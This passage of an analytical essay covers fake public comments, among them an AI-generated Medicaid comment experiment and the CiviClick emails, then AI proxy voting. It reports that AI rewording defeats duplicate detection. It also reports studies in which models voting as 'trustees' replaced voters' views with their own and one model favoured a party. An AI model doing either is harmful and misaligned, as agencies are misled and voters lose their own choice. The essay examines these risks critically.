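The industry campaign was supposed to get people's consent. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on it, about 50 cents per fake comment. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers. Most of the comments were to come from co-registration, in which people signing up for an offer, such as discounted children's films, would also see an invitation to oppose net neutrality.

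Nearly all the lead generators invented responses instead of asking people. They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed, and one used details stolen in a data breach. One comment used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier. Even if the companies had asked, the consent would have meant little, since people had come for a free trial or a cheap film. Inventing the answers was easier and gave the client much the same list of names.

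Six companies settled with the authorities. The payments and comment totals below come from Law & Crime and Insurance Journal (2023).

| Company | Fake comments in the FCC proceeding | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 | Up to $2.20 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 | 46 cents |
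| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient, which passed on other companies' responses | More than 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

The last column overstates the penalties, because several companies had also supplied fake responses to other campaigns. LCX, for example, fabricated responses used for about 900,000 comments to two other federal bodies. Four of the six companies paid less in penalties per comment than the 50 cents the campaign had spent, though it is unclear how much of that money each company received. The settlements also required Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media to change how they ran future campaigns.

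The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly about the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law, but the report did criticise them. Arbel writes that the organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's involvement. According to internal documents, the comments would give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, so the organisers evidently thought the number of comments mattered, regardless of the APA's rules.

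### The Idaho Medicaid experiment

The lead generators copied names from lists and reused text. Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested what a language model could add. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it impose work requirements on some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a federal website was taking comments on the request.

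Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about earlier Medicaid requests. Over four days in October 2019, a program submitted 1,001 of the model's comments, 55% of the 1,810 the site received. Many of the model's comments discussed relevant matters such as coverage, cost and paperwork, and some described personal experiences. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

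He also asked 108 people recruited online to tell the machine's comments from human ones. After some training on easier examples, they were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Agency staff who read comments for a living might have done better, but GPT-2 was also far weaker than any current model. A fabricated personal story can be especially harmful in a case like this, because officials want to hear from people who might lose their insurance and can't easily check what they say.

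### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It is a California agency, so the federal APA doesn't govern its rules, but it also takes public comments before it decides. In 2025 its board considered two rules to reduce smog from gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* explains that the rules set manufacturers rising targets for electric heat pumps, reaching 90% of heater sales by 2036, and charged a fee for each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

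More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote, while an item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republishes a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

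CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is believable after two rounds of outreach. But several of the emails came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and another thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The shared address may only mean that the platform sends messages for its users. The thank-you email suggests that its named sender hadn't read it carefully, but it doesn't prove that anyone forged it.

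The district's cybersecurity staff asked 172 people whose names appeared on comments whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

Whether AI wrote the emails is still disputed. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick hadn't used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The district found the emails suspicious after examining their language and technical data, but did not conclude that AI had generated them. The answer matters little to the three people who denied writing, but more to the district, because AI could have produced thousands of differently worded emails for its staff to sort.

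The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides. But by Klink's count, about 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. Klink said CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he said this in a sponsored article, and consultants use such claims to sell their services. The campaign's opponents also have a reason to stress its influence, since they want the board to reconsider.

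In February, Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) announced the first request for an official investigation. In March, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Astroturfing is running a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous public movement. Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

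The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area that used a different platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments attributed to them. In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce emails to county commissioners about a gas pipeline. When two commissioners replied, the constituents didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

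Groups that had supported the South Coast rules built their own tool, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which lets people search the comments for their names. It attributes most of the comments in its database to CiviClick and another firm, Swing Strategies. The tool may turn up more forgeries, but it can't measure how common they are, because people who find a comment they did send have little reason to report it.

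### What three denials out of five can show

Three of the five people who replied to the district, or 60%, denied sending a comment. Five replies are too few to conclude that 60% of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have shifted the result, runs from about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 emails. If only 15% of the names were unauthorised, three or more denials in five replies would happen less than 3% of the time. If 95% were, three or fewer denials would be about as rare.

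Even this range assumes that the five people who replied were typical of all 172 people named, and they may not have been. If only 17 names were forged, the district could have received the same replies because three of those 17 people were annoyed enough to answer, while only two of the 155 genuine commenters replied. It could also have received them if 155 names were forged and most of those people deleted the unexpected email. Some people may also have denied comments they had sent, because they had clicked on an advert months earlier and forgotten about it.

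For comparison, MeriTalk reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies. Depending on the agency, between 5% and 30% said they hadn't submitted the comment, and between 48% and 87% confirmed they had. If the true denial rate were 30%, five replies would include three or more denials about 16% of the time. If it were 5%, that would happen about 0.1% of the time. The South Coast denial rate therefore looks much worse than the lowest federal rate but not clearly worse than the highest.

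The three denials were still a good reason to investigate. CiviClick should have records of when each person agreed, what they saw, and whether they approved the text. Checking those records would answer more questions than sending another round of emails to people who may not reply.

### How the usual checks fail

Regulations.gov, the federal government's main comment site, requires little of commenters. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA, explains that a commenter types or attaches a comment, chooses whether to submit it as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously, and passes a reCAPTCHA test. Commenters get a confirmation email and tracking number only if they tick a box. GAO explains that the APA doesn't require people to identify themselves or agencies to verify who they are. Federal Times (2019) reports that GAO found federal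 comment forms accepted the name "Anonymous Anonymous", a single letter in each required box, or an invented address.

Duplicate detection is useful against form-letter campaigns. The software breaks each comment into short runs of words and groups comments that share many of them, so staff can read one letter instead of 5,000. AI can easily defeat this method by rewording each comment. "This rule will raise costs for small landlords like me" and "Small landlords such as myself will face higher costs under this rule" make the same point but don't share a single run of three words. Newer software can compare meanings, but it also groups comments from people who reached the same view independently.

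ACUS recommended that agencies use duplicate-detection tools and encourage organisers to submit one comment with many signatures. A group that does this is open about its campaign and gains nothing by having AI reword the letter. But some advocacy groups worry that agencies will treat organised comments as a nuisance. Free Press, a media-policy group, warned in response to a draft of the recommendation that comments from the public must not be handled like fraudulent ones. It said that mass participation is especially important for communities of colour, which harmful federal policies disproportionately affect. Grouping duplicate letters to save reading time is harmless, but an agency should not treat a large group of them as evidence of fraud.

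A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, or a check run in the background, meant to tell a human from a program. While testing reCAPTCHA for a new version of Regulations.gov, the General Services Administration, which runs the site, said that the tool does not require users to certify their identity and that they can always comment anonymously (GSA 2020). A forger can therefore pass the test and then type Ruth's name. The test could not help the South Coast district, which received its comments by email. It may also block legitimate commenters, such as a blind person who relies on an AI agent to use websites.

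Email confirmation would work better if agencies required it. The site would send a link to the address on the form and hold the comment until someone clicked it. This would stop a forger who used another person's real address, but not one who created a new address in that person's name. An AI agent that can read a person's inbox could click the link itself. People who comment from a friend's computer, or don't check their email before the deadline, might miss the chance to comment. GAO found that most comments at eight of the ten agencies it surveyed had no email address.

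The strongest check would be to require identity proofing before anyone could comment. This would have stopped most of the fake comments in the FCC case, because the lead generators had people's details but not their logins. But a login wouldn't show whether Ruth had read her letter. Identity proofing would also discourage people with something to fear and exclude those without the right documents. Losing their comments would be a serious drawback, because the agency's legal duty is to answer arguments.

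Agencies could instead put the burden on organisations that send comments in bulk, requiring each one to identify itself and its client and to keep a dated record of what every supporter saw and agreed to. An agency would need legal power to enforce this rule, and dishonest firms might avoid it by sending comments one at a time. But the rule would place no burden on ordinary commenters, and investigators would know whom to ask for the records. In the FCC case, a client that demanded this evidence would probably have discovered the fraud, since the lead generators had no real consents to show.

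### California's 2026 law

The Los Angeles Times published its investigation on February 17, 2026, and Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the next day. No legislator voted against it in any vote listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the law makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots".

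The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, has three main parts:

- In seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental decisions, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems or autonomous agents.
- People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
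- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being submitted information to a government agency or otherwise dealt with it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, concedes that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so the effect of excluding them was "not entirely clear". Either way, a comment Ruth submits through an AI agent would be hers, because she is taking part and the software is her tool.

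The ban on false representation is more useful, but it applies only to AI. If CiviClick didn't use AI, as Clevinger says, the ban wouldn't cover a case like South Coast's even if every disputed name were forged. It also wouldn't cover the copying done by the lead generators in the FCC case. Prosecutors would have to rely on laws against fraud or impersonation, as New York did. California's earlier law on bots doesn't help either, because it covers only attempts to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. A ban on submitting comments in someone's name without permission, by any method, would address the harm better.

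SB 1159 also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. The tool comes from a separate California law that requires large AI developers to help people detect their systems' output. The committee describes that law as covering images, audio and video, so the tool might expose a fake witness on a video call but wouldn't help with an email.

Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials have no clear way to decide whether AI wrote a comment, and would have to question the people who sent it. An agency could also label an unwelcome comment as AI and leave it out of the record. The committee responded by adding the protection for people's own use of AI and the ban on false representation. These changes removed some of the danger, but the limit on volume is still open to interpretation. The First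 Amendment Coalition gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to send records requests to many agencies to compare their practices. This use is legitimate, but an agency might not consider it "ordinary participation".

### Anonymous comments and help with writing

A warehouse worker who knows that her employer falsifies safety logs may have valuable information about a proposed safety rule, but she could lose her job if her name appears in the docket. Oakland Privacy points out that California's open-meeting law for local bodies already lets people comment under an alias. An agency has to answer good arguments whoever makes them, so it loses little by letting her comment anonymously. It may give less weight to her account of the logs because it can't question her, but it could still use her comment to decide what to investigate.

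Anonymous comments are much weaker as a measure of public opinion, because one person can send a thousand. Nader Afzalan, a planning technologist quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. A version of the delegation credential could confirm that one real person had approved the text while keeping her name out of the docket. The warehouse worker would still have to trust whoever held her name, and she might prefer not to comment. An agency could therefore consider the arguments in all comments but count only verified ones when reporting how many people support a rule. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the same article, favours lighter checks such as asking for a postcode, since people may stay away if they fear a data leak. A postcode is easy to fake, though, so this check will mostly identify honest commenters who live outside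 the area.

AI help has a similar claim to protection. The committee's analysis notes that it may be especially valuable to people who face barriers to taking part, including people with disabilities. For example, a roofer with dyslexia might know that a proposed ladder rule would cause falls on steep roofs. Without help, he might send two angry lines that the agency can dismiss. An AI agent could ask him how the falls would happen, find the clause responsible, and put his explanation into a form that the agency has to answer. Companies with lawyers already comment this way, so AI could do more for him than for them.

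A couple in Kent founded the British service Objector after spending what they estimated was hundreds of hours on the planning process to oppose a development near their home. Their software reads a planning application, looks for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact and writes the letter. It can help a neighbour with a real concern make a proper case. But if a person asks an agent to object to every project in the area, most of the letters will oppose buildings the person knows nothing about.

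An agent helping the roofer should ask about his experience and opinion before it drafts anything, and read the letter aloud to him before sending it. He could add a line saying that AI helped with the wording. Agencies should not discount his argument because of that line, or people who need the help will learn to hide that they used it.

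## Casting votes through an AI proxy

An agency can use a good argument in a comment no matter who wrote it, but a ballot contains no argument, and officials count it only because it records the choice of one eligible voter. Ruth's November ballot lists candidates for Congress and the county board, along with eight ballot measures, which are proposals that voters approve or reject directly. She has opinions about two measures and would happily let her agent decide the other six.

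US law treats voting as a personal act, so she can't. Some countries do let one person vote for another, though under tight limits.

### Human proxies in Britain and France

A British voter who can't get to the polling station may appoint a proxy to vote in her place. Buckinghamshire Council's *How to vote* lists accepted reasons, including being away on polling day, a medical problem or disability, and work or military service. All of these concern getting to the polling station rather than deciding how to vote. The applicant gives her National Insurance number, which officials check against government records to prevent fraud, according to Newcastle City Council's *Elections Act 2022*.

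Britain also limits each proxy to four voters, of whom at most two may be ordinary voters living in the UK, according to Dorset Council's *Summary of Elections Act changes for candidates and agents* (2024). The others must be overseas or in the armed forces or similar service. Under *Proxy Voting* (2024), a schedule to the Elections Act, a voter commits an offence if she applies to appoint someone she knows is already a proxy for four others. The schedule's original text, also titled *Proxy Voting*, requires a proxy at parliamentary elections in Northern Ireland to be a registered voter, which rules out software.

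In France, a voter can give a *procuration* to another voter, who goes to the polling station in their place. Ville de L'Isle-Adam's *Votes par procuration* tells residents to pick someone they trust, who will vote for the candidate the resident has chosen. Particle News' *Proxy voting still open for March 15 municipal elections in France* reports that a proxy may hold only one *procuration* made in France.

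In France, a voter with a certified digital identity can set up or cancel a *procuration* without visiting a police station, according to the government site Service Public. The French Ministry of Justice (2026) confirms that this applies to all political elections. To get the certification, the voter needs the new electronic identity card and must prove in person that the account is hers. Ville de Montpellier lets residents do this at the town hall. According to a record from the Assemblée nationale, there were 4.4 million *procurations* in 2024, and 75% of the voters who made one used the online procedure.

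France lets voters appoint a proxy online, but a human still casts the ballot. Because the ballot is secret, the absent voter can't check that her proxy followed her instructions.

Frazier points out in *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?* that Americans used proxies fairly often in colonial times. US public elections don't use them today. One likely reason is that states began adopting the secret ballot in the late 1880s, and a proxy necessarily learns how someone else wants to vote. Voting by mail also reduces the need for proxies, so a voter working abroad in November can fill in an absentee ballot herself.

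### Choosing a candidate and marking a ballot

Section 208 of the US Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write choose almost anyone to assist them. They may not choose their employer, an officer of their union, or an agent of either, presumably because those people could pressure them. The helper can read out the ballot and mark it, but the voter makes the choices.

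Software already marks ballots at voters' direction. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires polling places in federal elections to provide equipment that lets disabled voters vote privately and independently. A blind voter can listen to the candidates' names through headphones, press a button for each choice, and have the machine mark the ballot.

| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who marks the ballot? | Can the voter check it? |
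|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible voting machine | The voter | The machine | Usually, by reviewing her choices before she casts the ballot |
| Helper in the booth | The voter | The helper | Yes, if she can read the ballot or have it read back |
| British or French proxy | The voter, if the proxy follows her instructions | The proxy | No |
| AI voting guide | The voter, after getting advice | The voter | Yes |
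| AI proxy that works out her preferences | The software | The software | Only if it shows her the ballot first |

An AI agent that asked Ruth about each contest and entered her answers would work much like the accessible voting machine, although an election office would still have to approve it. If she instead told the agent, "You know what I'd want," it would be choosing her votes for her.

Some instructions fall in between. Ruth might tell the agent to follow her local newspaper's endorsements. Many people vote that way, but they mark the ballot themselves and can reject a candidate they dislike. If the agent fills in the whole ballot, she loses that chance.

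### The case for letting the agent choose

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders set out the case for AI proxies in their book *Rewiring Democracy*, excerpted in AI Frontiers as *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They argue that voters can tell their representatives little by picking one candidate every few years, which leaves the winner to guess their views on hundreds of issues. An agent that had learned a voter's views could convey far more.

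Voting through AI agents could also change what governments put on the ballot. Voters today can only accept or reject a ballot measure as written, so a popular idea can fail because of poor wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Schneier and Sanders suggest that if agents did the reading, a ballot could have hundreds of items, governments could hold votes more often, and voters could choose among several versions of a proposal. An agent would consult its owner only when her past behaviour didn't make her position clear. Schneier and Sanders even imagine a legislature in which millions of personal agents debate and vote on laws.

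Proponents expect AI proxies to widen participation. Poorer and less motivated people vote less, and equal access to a proxy could give them a more equal say. People whose party always loses in their district might also gain, since they would no longer depend on a single representative their neighbours chose.

Schneier and Sanders consider agents casting votes much more speculative than agents giving advice. They worry that an agent might misunderstand its owner, misdescribe a ballot question, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or get hacked. People form political opinions by learning and arguing, and Schneier and Sanders worry most that if agents do the arguing, people may lose this ability or come to accept the agent's account of what they believe.

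A ballot could address the valid complaint about yes-or-no questions without a proxy by letting people rank three versions of a measure. An agent would make it possible to put hundreds of questions on the ballot, but Ruth couldn't properly supervise the agent, because she can quickly check eight answers but not 300. Whoever writes the 300 questions would also gain a lot of power.

### How well models predict a person's choices

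An agent that votes without asking its owner must predict how the owner would vote. Researchers have tested this by giving language models facts about real people and comparing the models' predictions with what those people chose. A high score means little on its own, because a person's party is often enough to predict their vote.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1, to predict how respondents to a large US election survey had voted in three presidential elections. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted the votes of 5,141 voters with about 85% accuracy. But they had only two candidates to choose between, and ideology strongly predicts how people vote.

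Other tests used many more kinds of question. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the background details and earlier survey answers of people in a Dutch household panel, then had the models predict the same people's later answers on subjects such as politics, health and family. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital copies of 1,784 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put both the people and the copies through 19 new studies.

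The closest thing to a test on ballot measures comes from Brazil. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 people had made between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. He trained models on half the participants and tested them on the rest. He compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

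| Study | What the models predicted | Result with personal data | Simpler comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Votes for president in 2020 | 85% and 86% correct | 50% by tossing a coin |
| Jia and colleagues | Later survey answers | 54% exact matches at best | 52% with background details only; 48% with no personal data |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers in 19 new studies | 74.8% on a score that gives credit for near misses | 74.6% with demographics only; 63% with random answers |
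| Gudiño-Rosero | Left-wing Brazilians' choices of Lula's policies over others | At least 80% correct | 71% with the bundle rule |

The Dutch and American studies are discouraging for the idea that an agent can learn its owner's individual views. Giving the model hundreds of a person's earlier answers added almost nothing to what it could guess from traits such as age, income and party. In Peng and colleagues' study, the full data helped somewhat in ranking people against one another, but the correlation between people and their copies was still only about 0.2. The Brazilian result is better. The models predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the bundle rule cannot predict, between 65% and 77% of the time. These were older models, and newer ones may do better, but the sample was small and the models predicted left-wing and university-educated people more accurately.

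*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025), which predicted votes in Germany's 2017 federal election, also found that predictions depended heavily on party identification. With plenty of survey data to learn from, specially trained language models did no better than ordinary statistical methods, which are much cheaper to run. In one of those methods, scrambling the data on party identification lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of scrambling age, the next most useful item.

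An agent that predicted Ruth's views on ballot measures with 75% accuracy would get two of the eight wrong on average. Schneier and Sanders propose that the agent ask her when its prediction is uncertain. But a model's answers may be consistent even when they are wrong. When Qi and colleagues ran Claude five times on each voter, it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters, including most of those it got wrong. An agent that consulted Ruth only when its answers varied would almost never consult her.

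### Voting for what is good for her

Some people might want an agent that improves on their choices. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each had stated a position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini then recommended a party for each voter, and the researchers used political scientists' ratings of the parties' positions to measure how well it matched the voter's views.

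Gemini chose a party that fitted better than the one the person had voted for in slightly more than half of cases, a worse one in about 12%, and the same one in just over a third. The improvement was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested. But a person can have good reasons for a vote that three questions don't capture, such as distrust of a party's leader. If Gemini had been a proxy instead of an adviser, it would have changed nearly two-thirds of the votes.

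Gemini also favoured one party. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while a simple published formula using the same answers recommended it to 19%. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. In Holtdirk and colleagues' study, an older model without special training had predicted too many votes for both the AfD and Die Linke. A voter can't know which parties her own agent favours this year, and Atkinson and Saproza couldn't establish why Gemini favoured the AfD.

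An AI proxy's votes also depend on its instructions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two old ideas of representation. A delegate does what the voter wants, and a trustee does what he judges to be good for her. They had models vote for 100 invented Americans in both roles. On disputed questions, GPT-4o's votes as a delegate agreed with its own default opinion 63% of the time. As a trustee focused on people's long-term interests, it agreed 83% of the time. Across the models, the same change raised support for more immigration from 59% to 92%.

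On matters where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' views, which were also the models' default opinions. The models were replacing the voters' views with their own, both on these questions and on those without broad expert agreement.

### CivicU, premise by premise

Frazier imagines a State Y that offers its voters an AI system called VoteGPT. The system uses a person's social media, tax returns and streaming accounts to build a "CivicU", a digital copy that can fill in that person's ballot. In the first election, turnout is nearly 90%, the copies cast about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate for the House of Representatives sues.

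CivicU would probably vote the way people of Ruth's age, income and party usually do, although the story assumes that such data reveal how an individual would vote. Peng and colleagues asked people more than 500 direct questions and learned little more than they could have from demographics alone, and a list of films someone has watched is weaker evidence than those answers. State Y also suggests that CivicU may vote "better" than Ruth would. This conflicts with the developers' argument in court that CivicU and the voter are the same person, because CivicU would then sometimes overrule her.

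If copies cast a third of the votes in an election with 90% turnout, people cast the other two-thirds, which is 60% of eligible voters, an ordinary turnout for a US presidential election. State Y may therefore have raised its turnout by 30 points without getting any more people to think about the candidates.

State Y argues that the Constitution lets states decide the manner of elections and that no federal law bans AI agents. It also cites colonial proxies, although those proxies were people. The Constitution does let states decide the manner of congressional elections, but Congress can override them. A federal statute requires votes for the House to be cast by written or printed ballot or by an authorised voting machine, and a ballot printed by CivicU might comply. The candidate could reply that the Constitution has "the People" choose the House, and that a state's power over the manner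 of voting doesn't let it replace the people who choose.

Frazier sides with the candidate. He reads the Constitution as prohibiting officials from counting any vote "not explicitly cast by a human", though he doesn't tie this to a particular clause. His conclusion is reasonable, but his test is too easy to pass. If Ruth taps a button marked "Cast my CivicU ballot" without looking at it, a human has explicitly cast the vote. The rule would have to require that she made the choices, as the rules on helping disabled voters do.

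The developers compare CivicU to searching Google for advice. Commercial law gives their argument some support, because it treats software as the user's instrument and the software's acts as the user's own. But whether an act is personal depends on who made the decision, and a voter who searches Google still makes the decision herself.

Another problem in Frazier's story, which neither side raises in court, is that State Y runs the system while its own officials are on the ballot. An agent biased two points towards the governor may keep the government in power, which is a stronger incentive than the money a benefit office saves when its agent doesn't mention help with rent.

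### Shareholders and standing instructions

Company law, unlike election law, allows people to delegate their votes. Shareholders have long appointed proxies to vote at annual meetings, and most people who own shares through a mutual fund leave the voting to the fund's managers. Some large managers now let investors pick a voting policy from a short menu, such as one that favours environmental proposals, but few do. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2% of eligible investors signed up for Vanguard's pilot. The paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views and estimates how they would vote on every proposal. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by how much each person had invested. The paper presents shareholder voting as a place to test AI representation, and warns that investors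 might disengage even further.

ExxonMobil began a simpler programme, which involves no AI, in September 2025. It lets small investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. US rules normally let a shareholder grant a proxy only for the next meeting, according to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025). The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, said they would not recommend action against the company over the standing instructions.

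The programme lets investors leave free of charge or override the instruction at a particular meeting. They also get a reminder every year and still receive all the voting papers, according to Mondaq's *Exxon Mobil Introduces Investor Voting Program to Increase Retail Participation*. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*, which is critical of the scheme, notes that they can also exclude contested elections of directors and certain major transactions.

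Small investors hold almost 40% of Exxon's shares, and Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) gives the company's figure that 75% of those shares went unvoted at the previous annual meeting, or nearly 30% of all the company's shares. If every investor who didn't vote joined the programme, the board would start each contest with those votes. Exxon expects investors to welcome the programme because 90% of them backed the board over the past five years, according to BCLP's *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders* (2025). That figure presumably describes the minority who voted, and the others may think differently.

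New York City's comptroller proposed adding options for investors to give a standing instruction to follow someone other than the board. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2026, with 23.5% in favour. If the board opposed the proposal, any standing instructions in force would also have counted against it.

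The equivalent in a public election would be a permanent order to vote for whoever is in office. Shareholders can accept more of this risk because their votes come from their investment. A bigger investment brings more votes, and anyone who dislikes the result can sell. Ruth has one vote in her county however much she owns, and no stake she can sell if she dislikes the result. The features of Exxon's programme worth copying are the reminders and the override, but in a public election they would have to work without anyone learning how she voted.

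### Votes on a blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages shared money and software through rules on a blockchain, a public digital ledger. Members vote with tokens they own, and a program can carry out the result automatically. Turnout often falls well below 10%, and voting power is very concentrated. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and blockchains, cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in two DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which three to five voters could decide most votes.

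In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent to vote on such proposals and tested it on 3,383 past ones from eight organisations. It read each proposal and the members' discussion, looked at price movements, and picked the option it judged best for long-term growth. They report that its choices agreed strongly with the outcomes. But the agent could also see how the voting was going, and its price data covered three days either side of the vote, so it may partly have been following the majority. The researchers compared its choices with collective results, so they did not test whether it could represent a particular member.

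*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a system in which, at the last stage, software creates an agent for each group with an interest in a proposal, the agents score the proposal, and the organisation adopts the result without human review. The paper calls this process unbiased, which is hard to accept after Gemini's treatment of Die Linke. Agents that run on the same model may share its leanings even if they represent different interests.

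Agents could raise turnout in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by reading proposals for members, or they could give a few operators even more power. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes a cap on the share of votes that AI agents control, and notes that no existing DAO has one. Anyone can usually look up how each account voted on a blockchain, so a member can catch an agent that disobeyed her. Public elections can't offer the same check without ending the secret ballot.

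### One model and 300,000 votes

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote in a two-candidate race, and 300,000 of them use proxies that run on the same model. The model gets 2% of those votes (6,000) wrong, always in favour of the same candidate. Each error takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 12,000. A candidate who should have lost by 10,000 votes wins by 2,000.

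If the model makes the same number of mistakes at random, so that each is equally likely to help either candidate, most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the change in the margin is 2 × √6,000, or about 155 votes, and 95% of the time the change is less than about 300 votes. Random mistakes harm just as many voters but will rarely change who wins.

Random mistakes cancel out this well only when the proxy users are evenly divided. If they prefer one candidate by 60% to 40%, a random error is more likely to affect one of that candidate's supporters. On average, 3,600 votes would flip away from the candidate and 2,400 toward them, reducing the candidate's lead by 2,400. That is a fifth of the effect if all the errors went the same way.

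The 2% is an assumption, but the measured errors are of a similar size. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude's predictions for 2020 were off by 3.1 percentage points on the voters' overall split between the parties, and Llama's were off by 1.4. Among 300,000 votes, those errors would change the margin by about 18,600 and 8,400 votes. At 85% accuracy, about 45,000 people would also have their votes cast for the candidate they opposed, and most of those errors would not show up in the total.

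The errors were larger within groups. Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrat in 2020 by 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.5 points, which more than tripled the gender gap in its predictions. Running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help, because it made the same mistakes each time. Telling it not to under-represent racial groups roughly doubled its worst racial error in two of the three elections. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest gender error by 42% without significantly reducing accuracy.

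People make mistakes on ballots too, and a misleading advert can push many of them in the same direction. But they see different adverts and talk to different friends, so their mistakes are less likely to align. Britain lets one person cast proxy votes for at most four others, but AI proxies have no inherent limit, and a single company's model could cast 300,000 votes.

### Secrecy, bribes and hijacked agents

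The secret ballot protects voters by preventing them from proving how they voted. Someone who pays a voter $50 to support a candidate has to take her word that she did, which makes bribery a poor investment. The same uncertainty protects her from an employer or husband who threatens her over her vote.

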